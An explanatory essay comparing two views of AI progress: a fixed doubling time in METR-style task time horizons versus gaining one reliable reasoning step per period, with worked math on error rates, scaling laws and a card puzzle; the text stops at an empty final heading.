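# Will AI progress double at a fixed rate or add one reliable step at a time?

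## The disagreement and what is being measured

The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled human needs. For example, a system that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour has a time horizon of one hour. Forecasters plot time horizons against the systems' release dates and extend the line to estimate when AI will manage work that takes people days, weeks or months. The estimate depends heavily on what sort of line they extend, and in February 2025 two writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, disagreed about which sort to use.

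Rafael Harth started the exchange on 13 February 2025 with a post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, in which he put artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen. A commenter replied that a naive extrapolation gave a much earlier date. The commenter thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, but assumed six to be conservative, and estimated AI's horizon on mathematics at about 30 minutes. Seven doublings would raise that to 64 hours, or eight working days for a human, in 3.5 years.

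Harth answered that he found no fixed doubling time plausible, including four or six months, because he did not expect overall progress to be exponential. He expected AI systems to become able to do perhaps one more step reliably every N months, but did not specify N. He based this on how hard he thinks it is to keep a long argument free of mistakes.

The starting points in this exchange were guesses. The commenter had assumed an hour, but another participant thought 15 minutes was closer to the truth for software. Harth did not know of a benchmark that measured anything like this, though one appeared the following month.

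### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. Its staff describe their method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The first version used 170 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer tasks is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster, which takes eight hours.

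METR first times people doing the tasks. Most are professionals with about five years of experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times), because people's times differ by multiples and one very slow person would raise an ordinary average too much. METR excludes failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since often fewer than half of the human attempts at them succeed. For 21 tasks without usable human times, they relied on researchers' estimates.

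Then the AI system attempts the same tasks, about eight times each. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that lets a language model run commands and read the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure; where a task yields a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

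$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and the fit supplies $h$ and $\beta$. When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ gives the steepness with which success falls off as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms the formula has a simpler form in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

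$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suite has only two tasks. Three people finish the first in 10, 20 and 40 minutes, and a fourth gives up. The cube root of 10 × 20 × 40 is 20, so this is a 20-minute task. The other task comes out at 180 minutes by the same method. An AI system succeeds in six of eight runs on the 20-minute task and two of eight on the 180-minute task, so its odds of success are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3. The second task is nine times as long and the odds are one-ninth as high, so $\beta = 1$. The odds are even at 60 minutes, which is the 50% time horizon. This is lower than the arithmetic midpoint of 100 minutes because the fit works with ratios (60 is three times 20, and 180 is three times 60). On the same curve, the odds are 4 to 1 at 15 minutes, which is the 80% time horizon.

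A real suite has many tasks scattered around the curve, and the details of the fit can affect the estimate. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in the regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters away from extreme values, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The number of long tasks also matters. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

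A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. It is not how long the system can work unattended. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It is also not the longest task a system has solved, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that republishes the figures, introduces it in roughly those words before correctly describing the 50% threshold. In the paper by Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes but solved several tasks of more than four hours.

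The 50% is an average success rate across tasks, not the chance of success on every task of that length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are for a machine.

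The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers of METR's own code and skilled outsiders took to make a few real repairs to it. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and an outsider 81. METR's horizons use the time a capable person new to the project would take.

### Steps, errors and thresholds

Harth's claim uses a different unit, the step. In his post, he defines sequential reasoning as reasoning in several steps that each depend on the one before, so a step is one inference or action in such a chain. For example, someone repairing a program reads the error message, infers which function caused it, changes that function and runs the program again. If they infer the wrong function, the change and the rerun are wasted.

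METR also takes the steps of a long task to depend on one another, so the two sides of the 2025 exchange are at least talking about the same kind of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

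The per-step error rate is the chance that a single step goes wrong and is never corrected. It excludes mistakes that a system notices and fixes before they spoil the result, a process called error correction. If the per-step error rate is $\varepsilon$ and errors are independent, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At an error rate of 1%, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of a hundred steps about 37% of the time. The related hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given success so far.

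Whether a system with that error rate can do a hundred steps or only ten depends on the success threshold, which is the success rate at which one reads off the length. The commenter set it at 50%. Harth wrote "reliably" without giving a number, so any comparison of the two claims has to supply one. A higher threshold gives a much shorter length, as in the invented example, where the length was 60 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%.

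### Five kinds of growth on two kinds of chart

The doubling time is the calendar time in which the time horizon doubles. Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. If $h_0$ is the horizon today and $D$ the doubling time, the horizon after a time $t$ is

$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal amounts, this curve stays near the bottom for a long while and then climbs almost vertically. The doubling time is the same before and after the apparent bend, and the bend's position depends only on how the axis is scaled. A logarithmic chart gives equal heights to equal ratios, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as the distance from eight hours to sixteen. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $\log_2 h = \log_2 h_0 + t/D$, which is a straight line with slope $1/D$, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. METR's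 best-known chart is logarithmic, so a straight line on it indicates exponential progress, as the journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Kwa and colleagues estimated their doubling time (about seven months for 2019 to 2025) by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

Four other shapes come up in the debate. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of elapsed time, and its doubling time lengthens. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shortens. An S-curve speeds up, then slows towards a ceiling. The table gives an invented example of each, starting from a horizon of one hour.

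| Growth | Horizon in hours after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years | Ordinary chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (3 hours more each year) | 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 | Straight line | Steep at first, then ever flatter |
| Polynomial (square of years plus one) | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | Bends upwards gently | Steep at first, then ever flatter, but less so than linear |
| Exponential (doubles every 6 months) | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | Bends upwards sharply | Straight line |
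| Superexponential (2 doublings in the first year, then 3, 4 and 5) | 1, 4, 32, 512, 16,384 | Bends upwards more sharply still | Bends upwards |
| S-curve (ceiling of 40 hours) | 1, 3.7, 11.6, 24.9, 34.7 | Stretched S | Nearly straight at first, then levels off |

The five shapes are hard to tell apart after one year, but after four their values range from under two working days to about eight working years. Short stretches of data often cannot show which shape is correct. Kwa and colleagues note that the early part of an S-curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that a superexponential curve with a small enough acceleration is an exponential for practical purposes. Nobody can therefore predict a ceiling from data that show no levelling off. A downward bend on the logarithmic chart would be informative, but it would not by itself reveal a ceiling, because linear and polynomial growth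 also bend downwards there while rising without limit.

### Minutes and steps

Harth measures progress in steps, while the table uses hours of human time. A straight line on one scale may be a curve on the other, so Harth's claim does not necessarily belong in the table's linear row, or the commenter's in the exponential row.

The step model is the view that the number of steps a system can reliably chain grows by a fixed amount per period. Its implications for time horizons depend on how long humans need for a task of $n$ steps. If human time is proportional to $n$, one more step every N months makes the time horizon grow linearly. Harth expected somewhat faster growth, because he thinks that humans need more than twice the time for twice the steps. If they need three times as long, a system that goes from 4 steps to 8 triples its time horizon, and so does one that goes from 8 to 16, but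 the second tripling takes twice as many months. This growth is polynomial, so the curve bends upwards on an ordinary chart and flattens on a logarithmic one.

Now suppose instead that each additional step doubles the time a human needs, as happens when someone has to try every setting of a row of switches and the row gets one switch longer. Then an AI that gains one step every N months also doubles the length of the tasks it can do, measured in human time, every N months, and the two claims of February 2025 would no longer conflict. Harth did not think human time grows this fast. But his disagreement with the commenter is partly about how steps convert to human time, so it concerns people and tasks as well as machines.

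METR's records give some idea of how irregularly task time converts into steps. Kwa and colleagues designed 66 of the tasks in their suite as single steps, and these take between one and 30 seconds. Members of the group also watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI agent's steps may also differ from a person's. METR notes that agents take fewer actions and can often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error.

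There is no measure of steps comparable to METR's timings. Harth estimated that the best systems of early 2025 could take about four consecutive steps, but admitted that he had made the number up. He also said that a single high-level concept can hide hundreds of steps that earlier thinkers took. Testing his claim against measured time horizons therefore requires an assumption about how the time humans need grows with the number of steps.

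## The case for a fixed doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons from 2019 to 2025 lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. That alone is a weak reason to expect the same doubling time next year, so people who expect it usually offer a mechanism as well. The most common one uses Harth's own unit, the step, and has two premises: the number of steps a system can chain is inversely proportional to its per-step error rate, and that error rate falls by the same factor in every period.

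### From error rates to chain lengths

Setting the chance of success with independent errors, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, equal to a success threshold $q$ and solving for $n$ gives the longest chain the system can manage at that threshold:

$$n_q = \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is very close to $-\varepsilon$ when errors are rare. At a threshold of 50%, $-\ln q$ is 0.69, so the chain's length is about $0.69/\varepsilon$. An error rate of 1% gives 69 steps, 0.5% gives 138, and 0.1% gives about 690. Halving the error rate doubles the length, however small the error rate already is.

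*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to dispute the complaint that AI progress is petering out. It calculates that, at the 50% threshold, chains of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps require single-step accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the sixth requires about one. Someone who tested only single steps would think progress had nearly stopped, even though the chains were doubling in length as fast as ever.

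The formula may also explain why the 80% time horizon in METR's data has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. Ududec finds this surprising in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about the data, because success at 80% is much more demanding. In the simple model, $-\ln q$ is 0.22 at 80% and 0.69 at 50%, so the 80% length is always about a third of the 50% length. Both lengths therefore double in the same time as the error rate falls.

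The errors could also come from consistent gaps in ability. Suppose an AI agent has mastered 98% of the subtasks in software work and fails at the other 2% every time. A longer task contains more subtasks, so it is more likely to include one that the agent cannot do. If tasks draw their subtasks at random, the agent will complete about half of those with 34 subtasks, just as it would if it had a 2% chance of slipping at each one. Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of subtasks the agent cannot yet do, and learning half of those doubles the length of task it can complete half the time.

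This version fits METR's results better. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that when the same system attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A model that treats the runs as independent, with a success rate set by the task's length, predicts about 60%. Many of the failures apparently happen because a particular system can't do a particular task.

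### Why the error rate might keep halving

The second premise rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have observed in how AI models improve as developers use more computing power, or compute, to train them. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, connect these laws to errors as follows. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, it is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). If a step needs $T$ correct tokens in a row and the loss is $L$, the step succeeds with probability $e^{-LT}$, so its error rate is about $LT$ when that is small. The loss falls as a fixed power of training compute $C$, and the error rate falls with it:

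$$\varepsilon \propto C^{-\alpha}$$

This alone does not produce exponential progress. It does so if compute also grows exponentially, which it has. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years the error rate has fallen by a factor $g^{\alpha t}$ and the chain has lengthened by the same factor. The doubling time in years is

$$D = \frac{\ln 2}{\alpha \ln g}$$

which stays constant as long as $\alpha$ and $g$ do. The exponent $\alpha$ is small. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from a widely used scaling law that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.15. Progress looks steady only because developers have kept multiplying what they put in.

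Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming anything about steps. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) and that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, on their assumptions, the horizon must then be a power of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

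That derivation assumes the two straight lines, so it is not independent evidence that the horizon's line will continue. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of models within the same family is more useful here. The models in a family share their algorithms but differ in how much compute went into them. Under a power law, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute.

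This result bears directly on Harth's claim. If every additional step took the same multiple of compute, the number of steps would grow with the logarithm of compute. The line would then flatten, assuming human time is roughly proportional to steps. It did flatten somewhat at the top, which Whitfill and colleagues suspect is partly because the larger Llama models did not get more training data to match their size. When they corrected for that, the share rose to 95%. They do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. They also inferred the Qwen horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. Still, the result favours a power law over a logarithm, at least for models of that generation.

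The speed is harder to explain. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate as its systems' time horizons, and a doubling every seven months is about 3.3-fold growth a year. They also estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by about 3.5 a year, so effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, the 90-fold increase needed to halve the error takes 22 months, about three times the measured doubling time. Errors on METR's tasks must therefore have fallen much faster than the scaling law for text prediction implies, perhaps because developers also trained systems on programming tasks directly and let them reason at length before answering. The mechanism gives a good reason to expect a straight line but doesn't predict its slope, and whatever supplied the extra speed may not keep growing exponentially.

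The doubling time depends on algorithms about as much as on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons and more compute for the rest. The doubling time can stay constant only if their combined contribution doesn't shrink, which depends on the limits on inputs.

### One nine at a time

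Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy led the self-driving programme at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told the podcaster Patel that getting from a demonstration to a product is a "march of nines" in which each nine takes "a constant amount of work". He was warning against being impressed by demonstrations. A system that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and getting to 99% will take as much work again.

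When a system has to chain steps, adding nines of reliability at a steady rate makes the length of the tasks it can complete grow exponentially. With one nine of reliability (90%) on each step, the system has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 7 steps without an error. With two nines, that length is 69 steps, with three about 690, and with four about 6,900. Each added nine cuts the error rate to a tenth and makes the chain about ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. If a new nine arrives every 20 months, the length doubles about every six months.

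The argument from nines has the same form as Harth's claim, with a fixed amount added per period. Harth expects one more step every N months, and the argument from nines is that AI gains one more nine every N months. These lead to completely different futures because a step adds to the length of the chain, while a nine adds to the logarithm of that length. Observing that AI progresses in regular increments therefore does not help much unless one also says what goes up by one.

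Karpathy recalled getting through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. That is one nine every 20 to 30 months, which for a chain of steps would mean a doubling time of six to nine months. The match with METR's seven months is probably a coincidence, since he was unsure of the number and was talking about cars. He also said that each nine takes equal work, which means equal time only if people work at a steady rate. Under the scaling law, if halving the error takes 90 times the compute, a nine takes about three million times the compute, so nines arrive at regular intervals only while compute keeps multiplying.

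Each extra nine of reliability might take the same amount of work because developers fix the most frequent failures first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's most common fault spoils 5% of steps, the next 2.5%, the next 1.25% and so on, for a total of 10%. Fixing the first fault halves the total, and fixing the second halves it again. If every fix takes the same effort, the error rate falls exponentially with effort, and the length of the chain of steps the system can complete keeps doubling.

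But this depends on how frequent the rarer faults are. Suppose instead that their frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. After $k$ fixes, the remaining error is then roughly proportional to $1/k$. It halves between the tenth fix and the twentieth, but the next halving takes 20 more fixes and the one after that takes 40. Each fix adds about the same number of steps to the chain, as in the step model. The same work would produce exponential growth in the first case and linear growth in the second. Nobody has a list of faults that would show which case is closer to reality, so Karpathy's constant work per nine, observed in one field, may not carry over to others.

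### Does the task set produce the exponential?

The straight line can also be explained without steps. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of the time they take humans. The share of tasks that AI systems complete has risen by roughly the same amount each year, and the systems find longer tasks harder. Together these facts imply that the length of the tasks they can complete grows exponentially. Suppose a suite has ten tasks, which take humans 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on up to 512, and each new system solves one more than the last. The share solved rises by ten percentage points each time, and the length of the longest task solved doubles.

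The spacing of the tasks affects the shape of the score curve, but not how long a task a system can do. If the ten tasks had taken 50, 100, 150 minutes and so on up to 500, solving one more task per system would have meant linear growth of 50 minutes each time. But the same systems would not have scored that way. Systems that can handle tasks of up to 64, 128, 256 and 512 minutes would have solved 1, 2, 5 and 10 of the evenly spaced tasks, so their scores would have risen faster and faster. Even with the original spacing, the horizon would be flat if scores stopped rising.

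The exponential trend also does not come from the curve that METR fits to each system's results. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates, and they call the observed exponential growth "entirely empirical". When they refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve, some horizons changed a good deal, especially those between 2 and 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall trend.

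They do find a real dependence on the task set, in how difficulty rises with task length. Their statistical model estimates how hard each task is for AI from the systems' results and the time humans take. Over most of the range, each doubling of human time makes a task harder by about the same amount, but between 2 and 30 minutes difficulty barely rises. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

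Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The exponential therefore combines a roughly steady rise in ability with a roughly logarithmic relationship between a task's length and its difficulty. If that relationship changed, the same rise in ability would produce a different curve in hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the current maximum in the suite.

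The argument from steps gives a reason to expect a fixed doubling time, though the reason is only as good as the model. If each of a task's $n$ steps fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance of success is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. When errors are rare, this is approximately $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so success depends only on the product $\varepsilon n$. The logarithm of that product is $\log n - \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where the first term is the task's difficulty and the second is the system's ability, counted in nines of reliability. Doubling the number of steps therefore always adds the same amount of difficulty. The two accounts are compatible, because if systems gained nines at a steady rate, their measured ability would rise steadily and the length of the tasks they could complete would double at a fixed rate.

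The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes fits less well. Human time may be a poor guide to how many steps a task takes in that range, because people spend much of their time on short tasks reading instructions, which need not be hard for a machine.

### What the argument needs, and what the step model denies

The simplest form of the argument requires that errors are independent, that one uncorrected error ruins the task, that the time a human needs for a task is proportional to its number of steps, and that inputs to AI development keep growing exponentially. The argument can still work without some of these assumptions.

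Independence is less important than it looks. Ududec writes the chance of success as a product of conditional probabilities, each one the chance of getting a step right given that the earlier ones went well enough. This is always valid, whether or not the steps are independent. Suppose that the risk accumulates as a power of the number of steps, so that a chain succeeds with probability $e^{-cn^k}$. With $k=1$ this is the constant error rate from before. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, and if $k$ is above 1, it rises. The 50% length is

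$$n_{50} = \left(\frac{0.69}{c}\right)^{1/k}$$

If $c$ halves every $D$ months, this length doubles every $kD$ months. Growth is therefore exponential for any fixed $k$, and only the doubling time depends on $k$. Sinha and colleagues found in their experiments that step accuracy changes along a chain, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. Neither point refutes a fixed doubling time unless $k$ changes as systems improve.

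A system can also complete longer tasks by repairing more of its mistakes, even if it makes them just as often. If it gets 2% of its steps wrong but repairs half of those mistakes, its effective per-step error rate is 1% and its 50% length is 69 steps. If it learns to repair nine in ten, the rate drops to 0.2% and the length rises to about 350 steps.

The assumption about human time can be relaxed similarly. If twice the steps take people three times as long, as in the earlier example, and the number of steps doubles at a steady rate, human time still grows exponentially, with a shorter doubling time than the number of steps.

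The assumption that inputs grow exponentially is harder to drop. If compute grew only as a power of elapsed time, the error rate would also fall as a power of time, and the horizon would grow polynomially instead of exponentially. Fogelson and colleagues note that continued exponential growth in compute depends on revenue rising fast enough to pay for it.

Harth's claim does not depend on a shortage of compute. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, a system that gains one step every N months takes 69N months to go from 69 steps to 138, and 138N months to go from 138 to 276. Its error rate halves with each doubling in steps, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. On this reading, the step model is consistent with the formula for chains, but not with an error rate that falls by a constant factor per period.

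Someone who expects progress to come one step at a time could instead accept that the error rate on short chains halves on schedule, but argue that risk grows faster than any fixed power of the chain's length $n$. Suppose that each additional step doubled the total risk, so that a chain of $n$ steps succeeded with probability $e^{-c2^n}$. Halving $c$ would then allow exactly one more step at the same success rate, so if $c$ halved at regular intervals, the chain would grow by one step per interval.

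## The case for one more reliable step per period

Harth bases his expectation of one more step every N months on a theory of how people think. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he divides intellectual work between two functions of the brain. Thought generation is unconscious and supplies the ideas that pop into a person's head. Thought assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when someone mulls over an idea and gradually realises that it is worse than it first seemed. He thinks large language models have a thought generator but no specialised assessor. They can assess thoughts to some extent, but only by generating more of them.

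Harth compares such a model to a clever, well-read person who isn't concentrating and says the first thing that comes to mind. Sarah Constantin had made this comparison years earlier about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Harth thinks it explains why GPT-2 caught the grammar and mood of a scene but muddled the details, and why language models have more trouble with what they wrote 30 seconds ago than with their training data. It also makes him distrust AI benchmarks, most of which he suspects hardly measure assessment. He thinks the last IQ test he remembers taking hardly measured it either, because he mostly saw an answer at once or never found it.

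Harth admits that the evidence for the theory is thin. He says he can't defend it properly in under 20,000 words. When a commenter asked what he based it on, he pointed only to the resemblance between language models and inattentive people, and said it would be fair to reject the post for lack of evidence.

Language models went from subhuman to superhuman thought generation in a few years, and he allows that this part of the progress could be exponential. But he concludes from the theory that exponential progress in generation would not produce exponential progress overall, because improving one component alone brings less than proportional gains in overall performance.

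That doesn't follow. Suppose that performance is the square root of generation times assessment, and that assessment stays fixed. Generation then has to quadruple for performance to double, so performance grows less than proportionally. But if generation doubles every six months, performance still doubles at a constant rate, every twelve months. To rule out a constant doubling time, Harth needs a stronger assumption, such as that the weaker component puts a ceiling on performance, or that the resources required multiply with every step. He suggests the second in the thread, based on watching models work on a puzzle.

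### Seven cards in a circle

Harth expects the lack of an assessor to matter most in sequential reasoning, where nobody can guess the answer in one go. A generator can in principle manage without help by writing one step at a time, rereading the problem and its earlier steps before each new one. But one wrong step spoils the rest of the chain. To see how models cope, he used a puzzle that probably doesn't resemble anything in the literature and is about as easy as such a puzzle can be.

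Seven numbered cards lie in a circle. Four adjacent cards each sit between two cards that show the same number, and the other three each sit between two cards that show different numbers. The solver has to give a possible sequence.

Many people will first try making nearly all the numbers the same. Six zeros in a row give four adjacent cards neighbours that match each other, but the seventh card then sits between two zeros, so its neighbours wrongly match too. The solver may then notice that the condition only links every other card. The first, third and fifth must match, and so must the second, fourth and sixth. Those six cards can therefore alternate between two numbers, with a third number on the last card, giving 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. Harth also gives a four-step mechanical method in a footnote. It starts with seven different letters and applies the four matching conditions one at a time, changing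 a letter each time to make the condition true.

On 17 April 2023, GPT-4 immediately guessed an answer to the puzzle and got it completely wrong. After OpenAI updated the model on 13 June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning. It still usually failed, but unlike the older version, it was occasionally right. DeepSeek's ordinary model wrote a very long transcript, checking its conclusions and retrying. It found the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong solution. DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, solved the puzzle. Harth groups OpenAI's o3 with the DeepSeek models, because it also checks its conclusion and retries, and he groups o1 with the updated GPT-4.

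Harth says he used the first transcript he got from each model rather than picking favourable ones. In the thread he calls the puzzle "a fair data point", and it is, but it can't show much about the shape of progress. The results rank the models (no attempt at a chain, a failed attempt, a success) without measuring the distance between them, so they fit both linear and exponential growth. *A Bear Case*, an essay of predictions about AI progress, gives another reason not to rely on one puzzle: language models can be extremely good at one task and bad at a very similar one, even where any human who can do the first can do the second.

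### Four steps of what?

Harth places DeepSeek and o3 at four consecutive steps, a number he said he had made up. Getting from 0 to 1 on his scale requires an entire thought generator, which might be more than half of the total difficulty. The scale also leaves out scaffolding, because he thinks working out how to break up a task is usually the hardest part, and a scaffold often does some of that for the model.

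He also doubts that steps are all of one kind, and distinguishes three types of sequential reasoning, each contained in the one before:

- Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, including the deductions in the card puzzle.
- Type B is reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify. His chess example is retreating a bishop to one square so that it can move to a better one after castling, worked out without an engine's help.
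- Type C is forming a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about. Someone had to come up with "dietary fibre", for instance, as a single name for many different molecules.

In early 2025, Harth thought that language models could do a little of A, were arguably much worse at B, and were worse still at C, if they could do C at all. They did label the seven cards by whether their neighbours matched, which could be called a new concept, but they had seen the same technique countless times in training. He gives the example of a two-sentence proof in abstract algebra by GPT-4o. The proof could be so short because mathematicians had already done 99% of the work by building the concepts it used.

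Harth thinks progress on A is some evidence about C. His position is near the middle, between people who would extrapolate from A alone and people who think A is irrelevant. But he thinks almost all benchmarks, and mathematics problems in particular, test the easiest type. Software forecasts now include a similar distinction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

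Harth also discusses what he calls philosophical intelligence, in a section he describes as extremely speculative and asks readers to treat separately. This is the ability to reason well without clearly relevant training data or much feedback, as when someone wonders whether to leave a successful career. It is part of type B, and in his experience language models answer such questions by summarizing popular opinion. If he is right, a model may be able to chain far fewer steps on these questions than on a card puzzle.

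### How an exponential cost produces a straight line

Harth noticed that DeepSeek kept double-checking its work even when it was right. He thought this looked like a process in which difficulty would "grow exponentially with argument length". He gave no formula, but one is easy to write.

Suppose that a chain of $n$ steps costs $a\,b^n$ in computing, so that every additional step multiplies the cost by $b$. Suppose also that the amount developers can spend on a problem grows exponentially, from $B$ today to $B\,g^t$ after $t$ years. The longest chain they can afford is the one whose cost equals the budget:

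$$a\,b^n = B\,g^t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n(t) = \frac{\ln(B/a)}{\ln b} + \frac{\ln g}{\ln b}\,t$$

The right-hand side is a straight line in $t$, so developers who multiply their spending by $g$ every year gain the same number of steps each year, $\ln g/\ln b$. If the budget grows fivefold a year and each step doubles the cost, they gain about 2.3 steps a year, or one every five months. To gain ten steps a year with the same budget growth, $b$ would have to be about 1.17.

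Each added step can multiply the budget required if the system finds out only at the end whether its reasoning worked, which is roughly how Harth describes o3 and DeepSeek. If the system gets each step right with probability $p$, an attempt at $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$, so it needs $1/p^n$ attempts on average. That makes $b$ equal to $1/p$. With even odds on each step, a four-step chain takes 16 attempts on average and an eight-step chain takes 256. The table shows how many steps a fivefold increase in budget would add. It doesn't account for the larger budget that each attempt at a longer chain needs, which would make growth slightly slower than linear.

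| Chance of getting a step right | Cost multiplier per step ($b$) | Extra steps per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.3 |
| 67% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 85% | 1.17 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 31 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 160 |

Every row of the table gives linear growth, provided the system stays in that row. But training is supposed to make each step more reliable, which moves the system down the table. If the per-step error rate falls by a constant factor every year, as in the argument for a fixed doubling time, then $\ln b$ falls by about the same factor and the number of steps grows at least exponentially. So the two views differ on whether extra computing mainly allows more attempts at the same quality, which adds steps, or improves each step, which multiplies the number of steps. Harth's prediction requires that most of the gain come from more attempts, or that something keep the error rate from falling that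 fast.

The number of tries also stops growing exponentially with the length of the chain if the system can reliably check each step as it goes. With even odds on each step, an eight-step chain then takes about 16 tries at individual steps. Without the checks, it takes 256 attempts at the full chain, or 2,048 steps. When a commenter in the thread pointed out that people without aids such as paper can't do many steps without a mistake either, Harth agreed but did not think it mattered much. He said that someone who thinks about a problem for a month will take many wrong steps, but that these barely affect the result because performance is not very sensitive to errors when error correction is reliable. He was talking about humans, whom he credits with a proper assessor, but his point means that his case depends on AI systems being unable to get reliable error correction without one.

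### Linear gains elsewhere

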